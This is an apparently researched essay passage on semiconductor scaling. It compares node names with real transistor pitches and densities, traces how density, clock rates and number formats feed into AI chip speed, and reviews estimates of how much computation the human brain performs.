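The names are also a poor guide to which company's chips are denser. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* calculates that Intel's densest "10 nm" logic has about 100 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's densest "7 nm" logic about 91 million. Jones (2023), in *IEDM 2022*, estimates that TSMC's densest "5 nm" logic is 1.30 times as dense as Samsung's, while Samsung's first "3 nm" process is only 1.19 times as dense as its own "5 nm" one. By those estimates, Samsung's first "3 nm" process is less dense than TSMC's "5 nm". All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* warns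 that "2 nm" from three manufacturers can mean three different sets of dimensions.

### Gates and pitches

Besides gate length, two measurements describe a modern process better than its name does. The contacted gate pitch is the distance from the centre of one transistor's gate to the centre of the next, and the metal pitch is the same distance between neighbouring wires in the finest layer of wiring.

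Angstronomics measured an average gate pitch of 51 nanometres and a metal pitch of 28 nanometres in electron-microscope images of Apple's A15 phone chip, which TSMC made on its "5 nm" process, N5.

The gate length is harder for outsiders to establish. An article on SemiWiki gives N5 a channel "as small as 6 nm", but that figure comes from the product listing of a company that sells ready-made circuit designs. Lengths in such listings are often nominal and can be well below the length of the finished gate. The online encyclopedia WikiChip lists gate lengths of 8 and 10 nanometres, gate pitches of 54 and 60 nanometres and a metal pitch of 36 nanometres for a "5 nm" process that appears to be Samsung's. Physical gates are probably longer than any of these gate lengths. Cao and colleagues say that physical gates have shrunk to below 20 nanometres, and that the International Roadmap for Devices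 and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast, projects that they will stop shrinking at 14 nanometres in low-power chips and 12 in high-performance ones. Even a 6-nanometre channel would be longer than the 5-nanometre minimum.

The newest generation in volume production is "2 nm". TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that TSMC began mass production of its version, N2, in the last quarter of 2025 and planned to start up five factories for it in 2026. Intel's counterpart is 18A, whose name suggests 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* gives it a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a metal pitch of 32. Samsung's SF2 is sold in the Exynos 2600 phone chip, although TechInsights' *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (2026) reports that only 50 to 60% of SF2 chips come out working. Few figures for SF2's pitches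 are public, and TSMC also discloses little. For the generation as a whole, imec gives a gate pitch of about 48 nanometres and a metal pitch of 22.

Gates in these chips are still longer than 10 nanometres. In imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*, channels shorter than that first appear in a generation called A2, which Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) dates to about 2041. So neither "5 nm" nor "2 nm" chips have reached the 5-nanometre limit, and their gates are probably more than twice that long.

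The silicon channel on these chips really is about 5 nanometres thick. Chipmakers make it thin because the gate controls a thin channel better. But the 5-nanometre limit applies to the gate length, which is measured in a different direction.

### What sets the density

Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that all have the same height and sit in rows. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches. To compare processes, analysts use a formula that Mark Bohr of Intel promoted. It assumes a mix of 60% small logic gates, each with 4 transistors in a width of 3 gate pitches, and 40% flip-flops (circuits that store one bit), each with 32 transistors in a width of 19. This gives

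density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (gate pitch × cell height) ≈ 1.47 / (gate pitch × cell height)

N5 has cells 210 nanometres high, so the density is 1.47 divided by 51 × 210 square nanometres, or about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. Many people had assumed 171 million because they multiplied the density of TSMC's previous process by the improvement TSMC advertised. Apple's first N5 chip averages 134 million, which supports the lower figure.

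The table's N5 figures come from Angstronomics. The figures for TSMC's N3E come from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023). Those for N+3, a "7 nm" process from the Chinese company SMIC, come from Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026). The densities in the last two rows come from applying the formula to Intel's and imec's dimensions.

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Million transistors per mm² |
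|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 ("7 nm") | 57 | 32.5 | 228 | 113 |
| TSMC N5 ("5 nm") | 51 | 28 | 210 | 138 |
| TSMC N3E ("3 nm") | 48 | 23 | 143 | 215 |
| Intel 18A ("1.8 nm") | 50 | 32 | 160 | 184 |
| imec's "2 nm" generation | 48 | 22 | 132 | 233 |

If the names were lengths, going from 5 to 2 would multiply the density by 6.25. On these figures it rose about 1.7 times.

Gate length affects density only through the gate pitch, of which it is a minor part. The pitch is the sum of the gate length, two spacers (insulating walls on either side of the gate) and one contact (the metal plug that carries current to the source or drain). For example, a 48-nanometre pitch might consist of a 14-nanometre gate, two 7-nanometre spacers and a 20-nanometre contact. This split is illustrative, but the gate length fits the IRDS forecast. Cutting the gate to 5 nanometres reduces the pitch to 39 nanometres,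 which makes the chip 1.23 times as dense if nothing else changes.

A 2024 analysis on SemiWiki gives a more optimistic estimate: transistors with two-dimensional channels could have 5-nanometre gates at a pitch of about 30 nanometres, compared with about 50 today, which would make them 1.67 times as dense. Today's gates are already shorter than 20 nanometres, so shortening them to 5 would provide less than 15 nanometres of the 20-nanometre reduction in pitch. The rest would have to come from the spacers and contacts. That may be possible, because by James's figures the two-dimensional transistors from imec, ASML and TSMC already leave only 22 nanometres of each pitch for everything except the gate, less than the roughly 25 in the SemiWiki estimate.

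Spacers and contacts are hard to shrink because a thinner spacer brings the gate closer to the contact, adding capacitance that slows the circuit, and a narrower contact has more resistance. For N3B, its first "3 nm" process, TSMC developed a new way of forming contacts that lowered their resistance by 45%, and reached a gate pitch of 45 nanometres, the tightest any chipmaker had reported at the time. The N3E version, which most customers were expected to use, went back to 48 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner describe 48 nanometres as the practical limit for manufacturing, even with the best lithography. Intel has used 50 nanometres for Intel 4, Intel 3 and 18A, and conference figures from the VLSI Symposium (2026) show the same pitch for 18A's successor, 18A-P.

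Most of the recent gains have come from reducing cell height rather than gate pitch. Between N5 and N3E, the gate pitch fell by 6% and the cell height by 32%. Designers lower the height by using fewer fins in each transistor, running fewer wires across each cell, and putting the gate's contact directly above the channel instead of beside it. Wires also limit how short cells can get, since thin, crowded wires have too much resistance and capacitance.

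These gains apply only to logic. SRAM, the fast memory on the same chip, has almost stopped shrinking. WikiChip Fuse found that N3E's memory cell is identical to N5's. According to SemiWiki's 2024 analysis, logic fills slightly less than half of a typical advanced chip and memory slightly less than a third. If half the chip becomes 1.56 times as dense, as logic did between N5 and N3E, and the rest stays the same, the whole chip becomes only 1.22 times as dense.

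### The roadmaps

Forecasters have long expected transistors to stop shrinking. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reports that the industry's 2015 roadmap predicted shrinking would become uneconomical by 2021, with further gains coming from layers of transistors. According to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, a later white paper for the IRDS moved the date to 2024, by which time there would be "no room for contact placement" and the channel length would level off at around 12 nanometres. These forecasts were close on pitch, which has gone from 51 nanometres in N5 to about 48 in the "2 nm" generation, and right that density would keep rising.

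Ohara (2026), in *FinFETを超えるGAA構造の威力！ Samsung推進のMBCFETが実現する高性能チップの未来*, wrote in January that the 2024 edition of the IRDS was still unfinished and that few people consulted the IRDS any more. Engineers now look more to imec, which plans its roadmap with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and other companies.

In the latest roadmap, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, the gate pitch falls from 48 nanometres to 45 in 2028 and 42 in 2030 or 2031, then stays at 42 until at least 2035. In 2038 it reaches 39, the same pitch that the 5-nanometre gate gave in the illustration above. From 2026 to 2038, the cell height falls from 132 nanometres to 50. By the formula, the 2038 dimensions give about 756 million transistors per square millimetre, 3.25 times today's density. Density would therefore double about every seven years, roughly the pace since N5, rather than every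 two years as Moore expected.

Even this pace may be optimistic, because the dates keep slipping. Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva* reports that only about a year earlier, imec expected the 2038 generation in 2035. SemiWiki's 2024 analysis expected almost the same density, 757 million, by 2034. Another imec chart, in Wccftech's *Sub-1nm process node technology won't arrive till 2034*, puts the 2038 generation in 2040 and A2 in 2043.

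Mamaluy's group and Asterisk's essay both predicted that gates would reach 5 nanometres by about 2030, but the current roadmap keeps them longer than 10 nanometres until the 2040s. At that point imec expects silicon itself to be the problem, because channels this short have to be very thin, and current drops sharply in very thin silicon. This is why imec is turning to two-dimensional materials. Sceptics who say that shrinking is nearly over therefore have a better case from gate pitch than from gate length.

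### Density without shrinking

Chipmakers have four main ways to add transistors to a given area once the gate pitch stops falling, and three are already in products. The first is the nanosheet transistor, also called gate-all-around, which replaces the upright fin with thin horizontal sheets of silicon. The gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides, whereas it covers only three sides of a fin. This gives it better control of the channel, which reduces leakage when the channel is short. Stacking the sheets also fits more channel into the same area, so designers can make the cell shorter. TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026) found four sheets in each transistor of Intel's 18A laptop chip. The gain in density is modest. TSMC claims that N2 is 1.15 times as dense as its "3 nm" generation for a chip that is half logic, 30% SRAM and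 20% analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. Nanosheets should last for at least three generations, according to imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap*.

Power delivery from the back of the chip is also in production. On most chips, current enters at the top and passes down through fifteen or more layers of wiring to the transistors, competing for space with the signal wires. Jones notes that this path has a resistance of about 550 ohms in TSMC's "3 nm" process and estimates that delivery from the back could cut it more than tenfold. It also frees space on the front for signal wires. Intel uses it in 18A and claims a density gain of roughly 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Intel has used some of the freed space to relax the metal pitch, which is 36 nanometres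 in the laptop chip although the process allows 32. SMIC's "7 nm" process can therefore have a finer pitch, 32.5 nanometres, and still be much less dense. TSMC claims a gain of 7 to 10% for its version, A16, which it scheduled for the second half of 2026.

Chipmakers could raise density further by stacking the n-type and p-type transistors in a logic cell, which now sit side by side with a gap between them, but production of these stacked transistors, called complementary FETs or CFETs, is years away. Always Be Curious reports that Intel's experiments shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50%, which would make them 1.4 to 2 times as dense. Wccftech gives a gain of up to 80% as the technology matures. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* reports that imec demonstrated a working device with a contact on the back in 2024. UDN's *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動* reports that TSMC has got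 as far as test circuits of about 1,000 transistors. Imec's roadmap lists CFETs as the leading candidate for production in about 2033, whereas SemiWiki's 2024 analysis expected them around 2029. The roadmap's density for 2038 already includes CFETs, so their gain should not be added to the 756 million.

The fourth way is to bond whole chips together. AMD already sells processors with a layer of memory above or below the main chip. Huawei plans to go further with a method it calls LogicFolding, which splits a single block of logic between two chips bonded face to face. This saves area and shortens the longest wires. Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9030, does not use LogicFolding yet. Huawei's roadmap reaches 215 million transistors per square millimetre by 2030 and 295 million by 2031, but Ahmad and Wagner point out that these figures include the transistors in every layer above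 a given patch of the package. Counting the same way, they got 460 million in 2026 for AMD's MI450X accelerator, which has a "2 nm" chip on top of a "3 nm" one.

Unlike shrinking, bonding chips saves space without making transistors cheaper, because a two-layer chip needs about twice as much processed silicon. Heat from the lower layer is also harder to remove. The other methods may not restore the historical decline in cost per transistor either. SemiWiki's 2024 analysis projected that the price of a logic transistor would rise at TSMC's "2 nm" generation and again with the first CFETs.

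In 2021, the essayist Veedrac gave a much more hopeful estimate, arguing that AI progress would not stall for lack of better chips. Veedrac found that transistor density had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century, and that the IRDS roadmap implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by around 2028, roughly 20 times the density of Nvidia's GPUs at the time (about 50 million). Veedrac then imagined stacking 100 layers into a block, and later making transistors with a hundredth as many atoms each as those in the block. These were rough estimates of what physics allows, and the last two had no dates.

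Veedrac's density estimate has not held up. imec's current dimensions for 2028 work out at about 285 million transistors per square millimetre, less than a third of Veedrac's figure, and even the 2038 generation falls short of a billion. The factor of 20 was also too generous from the start, because it came from comparing the average density of a whole GPU, including memory and other circuits that shrink slowly, with the density of ideal logic. TSMC's densest "7 nm" logic had already reached about 91 million. Chipmakers have begun stacking logic, but the MI450X has two layers rather than 100. Counting both layers, the densest logic has become about 3.3 times as dense since N5 entered production in 2020, a doubling roughly every three and a half years.

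## From transistors to operations per second on one chip

An AI chip does most of its arithmetic in multiply-add units, circuits that multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. A unit can do this once per tick of the chip's clock, and engineers count it as two operations. A chip's peak speed is therefore roughly

speed ≈ 2 × (transistors × share used for arithmetic ÷ transistors per multiply-add unit) × clock rate

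Suppose a chip has 100 billion transistors, and a tenth of them are in multiply-add units of 10,000 transistors each, giving a million units. Each unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 1.5 gigahertz, or 1.5 billion cycles a second, the chip performs 2 × 10⁶ × 1.5 × 10⁹ = 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Smaller transistors increase the number that fit on the chip, while the other numbers in the calculation depend mostly on design and heat.

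The figure of 10,000 is about right for 16-bit numbers. Long multiplication of two n-digit binary numbers produces n² one-digit products, and a textbook circuit uses about 34 transistors to form each one and add it to the rest. A 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant binary digits, so the multiplication takes about 4,100 transistors. Handling the exponents and adding the product to the running total takes several thousand more.

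The share of transistors used for arithmetic can be checked against a real chip. According to AMD, its MI455X accelerator, launched in July 2026, has 320 billion transistors, a peak clock rate of 2.4 gigahertz and a peak speed of 20.1 petaFLOP/s (20.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) on 8-bit numbers. Working backwards through the formula gives 4.2 million 8-bit units, or one for every 76,000 transistors. If an 8-bit unit takes about 3,000 transistors, only about 4% of the chip's transistors do this arithmetic.

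The remaining transistors store data, move it and control the order of operations. The MI455X's largest on-chip memory holds 192 megabytes, which at six transistors per bit takes about 9 billion transistors. Long wires also need repeaters, which are circuits that restore a fading signal. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) put repeaters at 50 to 80% of the logic gates on high-performance chips of the time.

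This overhead is hard to reduce by much. *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2024), describes a test chip made with TSMC's "5 nm" process that performs 512 8-bit multiply-adds per tick in 0.153 square millimetres. That area holds about 21 million transistors at the process's logic density, or 41,000 per multiply-add. So even a chip that does little else needs more than half as many transistors per multiply-add as AMD's product.

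Real programs do not reach the peak that the formula gives. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), from the research organisation Epoch AI, cites speeds of 20 to 70% of the peak for training AI models and 5 to 20% for common supercomputer workloads.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

For decades, smaller transistors also raised the clock rate, as Dennard's rule explains. A transistor's power is its switching energy (capacitance times voltage squared) multiplied by the clock rate. Suppose a chipmaker cuts every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 of their former values. The capacitance falls to 0.7, the square of the voltage falls to 0.49, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often, so its power falls by half. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. The chip does 2.8 times as much work (2 × 1.4), less than the fourfold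 gain Kurzweil counted.

Clock rates rose faster than the rule predicts. According to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022), the clock rates of Intel's processors rose by a factor of 200 from the 386 of 1986 to the Pentium 4 of 2003, while their channels became 11 times shorter. Under the rule, the shorter channels account for a factor of 11, and most of the remaining factor of 18 came from designs that did less work in each tick.

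Heat ended this. Horowitz (2014) traced the rise in heat per unit of area to two departures from the rule: clock rates had risen faster than it prescribed, and voltages had fallen more slowly. Voltage is the more fundamental problem because, given the 60-millivolt minimum that heat imposes, lowering a transistor's turn-on voltage by 60 millivolts lets up to ten times as much current leak when it is off. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, adds that supply voltages became hard to reduce below about 1 volt, and that the gate's insulator leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Chipmakers fixed the insulator in 2007 by changing to materials such as hafnium oxide, but they had no similar fix for the voltage.

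With the voltage fixed, the same shrink doubles the heat per square millimetre in every generation if the clock rate rises, and multiplies it by 1.4 if the clock rate stays constant. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004, and designers began to leave part of each chip idle at any moment. They also put several cores on a chip, as *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) recounts. Two cores running at half the clock rate and 0.8 of the voltage can do the work of one fast core using 64% of its power, provided the work divides evenly between them.

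The MI455X runs at 2.4 gigahertz, slower than the processor Intel cancelled 22 years earlier. The sceptics' premise that speed depends on transistor size was strongest before the mid-2000s, when shrinking transistors raised both the number on a chip and the clock rate. Since then, shrinking has mainly raised the number of transistors.

### More arithmetic from each transistor

Designers have found other ways to raise speed. Before a chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In Dally's figures for an old "45 nm" process, this preparation uses 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a 16-bit multiply-add uses only 1.5. Nvidia reduced this overhead with the tensor core, a unit that multiplies small blocks of numbers in response to a single instruction. Each instruction still needs 30 picojoules of preparation, but it now does 110 picojoules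 of arithmetic, enough for about 73 multiply-adds. The total per multiply-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 1.9.

Specialised units can improve performance more than several generations of transistor shrinking. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that specialised chips made on a "12 nm" process can outperform "7 nm" and "5 nm" chips on deep-learning tasks.

Shorter number formats also save transistors. A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) has 24 significant binary digits, so its multiplier needs 576 one-digit products. An FP16 (16-bit) multiplier needs 121, and one for a common 8-bit format needs 16. Coarse numbers are accurate enough for AI models because each result adds up many products. Compared with ordinary cores on the same chip running in FP32, tensor cores in Epoch AI's 2023 data were on average about 8 times as fast in FP16 and about 13 times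 as fast on 8-bit integers.

The gap has since widened. Nvidia lists its Rubin accelerator at 0.13 petaFLOP/s in ordinary FP32, 4 in FP16, 17.5 in 8-bit floating point and 35 in 4-bit, which is 269 times the FP32 figure. Designers also drop formats that customers stop using. Rubin performs only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, about an eighth as many as Nvidia's 2022 H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*.

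Comparisons between chips therefore mean little unless they use the same number format. The table gives peak speeds in petaFLOP/s, excluding the speedup that Nvidia and AMD advertise from skipping zeros. The MI355X's figures come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, except the 8-bit one. That article lists 10 for 8-bit, but ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) describes a fourfold gain from the MI355X to the MI455X, which implies 5.

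| Accelerator | FP32, ordinary cores | FP16, matrix units | 8-bit, matrix units | 4-bit, matrix units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.98 (integers) | none |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 0.16 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 0.32 | 5.0 | 20.1 | 40.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 0.13 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 35 |

Both 2026 chips are existing products. Rubin was already running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle by November, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

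These chips are fast partly because they are large. A lithography machine can print only about 800 square millimetres at once, so Nvidia joins two dies (separate pieces of silicon) of roughly that size in one package. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* cites reports that Nvidia dropped a four-die version because of technical problems. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that Google's TPU 8t, which has a single compute die, reaches 12.6 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. That is about 70% of the speed of each of Rubin's two dies.

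### How much smaller transistors contributed

Between Nvidia's K20X of 2012 and its B200 of 2024, the speed of a single chip on AI work rose about 5,000-fold, from 3.94 trillion to 20,000 trillion operations a second. Dally attributes a factor of 32 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions such as those of the tensor cores, 3 to better manufacturing processes, 2 to skipping zeros and 2 to larger dies. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), which gives an earlier version of this breakdown, attributes only a factor of 2.5 to manufacturing, out of a 1,000-fold gain.

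These figures understate what shrinking contributed. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion, roughly 29 times as many, and larger dies explain only a small part of that increase. Dally does not define "process" in his slides, but the factor of 3 may be closer to the saving in energy per operation, which matters because a chip can use only as many transistors as it can keep cool.

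Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, ran at 1.48 gigahertz and reached 21.2 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Nvidia. Its clock rate is about 2.3 gigahertz if each of its 224 processor blocks has 128 ordinary cores, as in Nvidia's earlier chips.

| | P100 (2016) | Rubin (2026) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
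| Area (mm²) | 610 | about 1,600 | 2.6 times |
| Million transistors per mm² | 25 | about 210 | 8.4 times |
| Clock rate (GHz) | 1.48 | about 2.3 | 1.5 times |
| FP16 units per billion transistors | 470 | about 2,600 | 5.6 times |
| FP16 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 21.2 | 4,000 | 189 times |

Smaller transistors account for the rise in density and perhaps for the rise in clock rate, which together contributed a factor of about 13. The larger package and denser arithmetic contributed a factor of about 15, so shrinking supplied about half of the decade's progress in FP16, measured in doublings. If Rubin's transistor count includes smaller dies beside the two large ones, density rose somewhat less and area somewhat more than these figures assume. The P100 had no faster format than FP16, while Rubin is nearly nine times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in FP16. With each chip in its fastest format,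 the total gain is a factor of about 1,650, of which shrinking still contributes a factor of only about 13.

An article in IEEE Spectrum traces AI's milestones through the process generations, from "40 nm" chips for the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest to "5 nm" chips for the first ChatGPT, and argues that better transistors made the other advances possible. This argument has some merit. At 10,000 transistors each, Rubin's FP16 units alone would use more than half of all the transistors on a P100. But a designer with a fixed number of transistors can still choose how to use them. AMD raised its transistor count by 72% between the MI355X and the MI455X and quadrupled the 4-bit speed, so the 4-bit speed per transistor rose to 2.3 times its earlier level.

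Some of these choices are running out. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts growth in raw speed per chip at about 1.6 times a year since 2015, and attributes it mainly to better designs, denser transistors and lower precision. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, but the usual formats have already fallen from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room below that, so it is reasonable to expect slower progress. Growth in FP32 speed is a fair guide to progress without further cuts in precision. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, FP32 speed doubled about every 2.3 years, which is growth of 1.35 times a year. Over ten years, that rate gives a factor of 20, compared with about 110 at 1.6 times a year.

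### A forecast with a size limit built in

In 2022, Epoch AI turned a limit on transistor size into a limit on a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* started from 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The researchers considered 21 features, discarded those that tracked neither speed nor time closely or had no plausible causal link to speed, and kept the two that gave the best simple model: the number of cores, and the process size (the number in the process's name). The fitted equation is

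log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

Under this equation, doubling the cores makes a chip 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size with the same number of cores makes it 1.3 times as fast. Core count and process size together account for 95% of the variation in speed. Cores alone account for 94% and process size alone for 51%, though smaller transistors also make room for more cores. The researchers warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal effects because core count and process size are correlated.

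They then projected both trends forward until each hit a limit. They drew the limit on process size at random from a distribution with what they call a hard boundary at 0.7 nanometres, a median of 1.5, and nearly all its weight below 3. Once transistors stopped shrinking, a chip could gain cores only by giving each core fewer transistors. The researchers set a minimum for that too, most likely between the historical low of 600,000 transistors per core and the roughly 2.5 million of the leanest GPUs used in machine learning. Across 1,000 simulations, the median year in which transistors stopped shrinking was 2030. Chips stopped improving between 2027 and 2035, with a median of 2033, at a ceiling of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32.

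The forecast supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because it leaves out so much. It covers only ordinary cores in FP32, not tensor cores or shorter formats. It also excludes three-dimensional chips and other kinds of computer, such as quantum or brain-like ones. It does not model heat separately, and it assumes that a program can use any number of cores at once.

In the same format, the forecast has held up well so far. The MI355X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2025, and Rubin and the MI455X reached 1.3 × 10¹⁴ and 3.15 × 10¹⁴ in 2026, all already within the predicted range. Putting Rubin's estimated 28,672 cores and its "3 nm" process into the equation gives 0.94 × 10¹⁴, about 28% too low, which is respectable for a chip released five years after the data ended. But the number of transistors per core has not fallen as predicted. Rubin has nearly 12 million per core because Nvidia used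 its extra transistors for tensor cores and the circuits that feed them. If Rubin had the same number of transistors but only 1.35 million per core, about the middle of Epoch AI's range, it would have some 250,000 cores and reach about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in FP32, near the top of the range predicted for the ceiling.

AI companies mostly train and run their models in formats that the ceiling does not cover. Rubin is 31 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, and if that ratio held, the ceiling would be 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in FP16. This conversion is rough because tensor cores and ordinary cores must split the chip's transistors between them.

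The 0.7-nanometre limit is also weaker than it looks. It is the width of an experimental fin, a layer of molybdenum disulfide about one molecule thick, but the forecast applies it to process names. Epoch AI acknowledges that process size "seems to be a made-up term" but found that it followed real dimensions closely in the past, which it no longer does. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a sequel to Veedrac's essay, finds that the densest chips gained only about 35% in density from TSMC's "3 nm" generation. On imec's roadmap, a process called "0.7 nm" would still have gates more than 10 nanometres long, so the forecast ends the shrinking while gates are still more than twice the 5-nanometre limit.

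Epoch AI seems too pessimistic about bigger chips. It estimates that a tenfold increase in die size would raise speed only about threefold, based on Pollack's rule that performance grows with the square root of area. But that rule describes a single complicated core. A GPU uses extra area for more cores, and in Epoch AI's own equation ten times the cores give 8.3 times the speed.

### The formula with a 5-nanometre gate

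The worked example at the start gave 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 100 billion transistors. With a 5-nanometre gate, the earlier illustrative pitch shrinks from 48 nanometres to 39, so the same area holds 123 billion transistors and the speed rises to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. SemiWiki's more optimistic density gain of 1.67 times would raise the speed to 5 × 10¹⁵. If half the chip is memory that does not shrink, and the designer keeps the same ratio of memory to logic, the two speeds fall to 3.3 × 10¹⁵ and 3.8 × 10¹⁵.

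Shrinking the gate from 5 nanometres to zero, the extreme case, would reduce the pitch from 39 nanometres to 34 and raise the chip's speed from 3.7 × 10¹⁵ to 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. On this illustrative split of the pitch, the 5-nanometre limit therefore rules out a speed gain of at most about 15%.

Every other factor in the formula has more room to improve. Using a fifth of the transistors for arithmetic instead of a tenth would double the speed. So would adding a second die or, where the software works at lower precision, halving the bits per number. The transistor density that imec expects in 2038 would bring the example chip to nearly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, even with gates still longer than 10 nanometres. AMD quadrupled its chips' 4-bit speed in about a year.

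A shorter gate might also switch faster, but heat has limited clock rates since the mid-2000s and could cancel the gain in density too. A chip with 1.23 times as many transistors at the same clock rate gives off no more heat only if each transistor uses 19% less energy. A shorter gate has less capacitance, which helps, but much of the charge in a circuit sits on the wires. If the energy per transistor did not fall, the designer would have to slow the clock by 19% to keep heat constant, and the chip would be back at 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

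## How much computation the brain performs

In the last worked example, a chip with 5-nanometre gates reached 3.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The sceptics' third premise is that the brain performs more computation than such chips can. Published estimates of the computation needed to match the brain range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, partly because the people making them are answering different questions.

### Three meanings of "brain level"

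A machine might match the brain by simulating its biology, carrying out the same computation, or performing the same tasks.

Reproducing the biology is the most demanding approach. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's activity at a chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

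The computation needed to emulate a brain depends on how much biological detail matters, which nobody knows. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, collects the main estimates. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a simplified network model and 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between a network of firing neurons, estimated at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a model of the cells' chemistry, estimated at 10²⁵.

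Matching the brain's computation may take much less computing power than simulating its cells in detail, because much of what happens in a cell keeps it alive and may have nothing to do with thinking. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with Nvidia's V100 accelerator, which has about 20 billion transistors and a clock rate of about a gigahertz. It performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per clock tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹, which is 200,000 times as much. Estimates that count synapses, the connections between neurons, could be too high for the same reason, or too low if a lot of computation goes on inside each neuron.

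A machine doesn't have to work like a brain to perform the same tasks. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through far more positions than any person could. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge can show that a certain number of bricks would be enough, but not that fewer would fail. To conclude that machines won't be able to do what the brain does, the sceptics need to know the minimum computation those tasks require, and studying the brain mostly shows how much would be sufficient.

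### Counting signals

The most common method of estimating the brain's computation multiplies the number of synapses by how often each one receives a signal and by the number of operations needed to represent the signal's effect. A neuron signals by firing, which sends an electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre to its synapses with other neurons. Each spike slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. If the voltage gets high enough, that neuron fires too.

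The brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second across the brain. If a spike only adds a number to a running total, it takes one operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike to cover how a synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Synapses seem to have few distinguishable strengths (one study estimated that each stores at least 4.7 bits), and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough.

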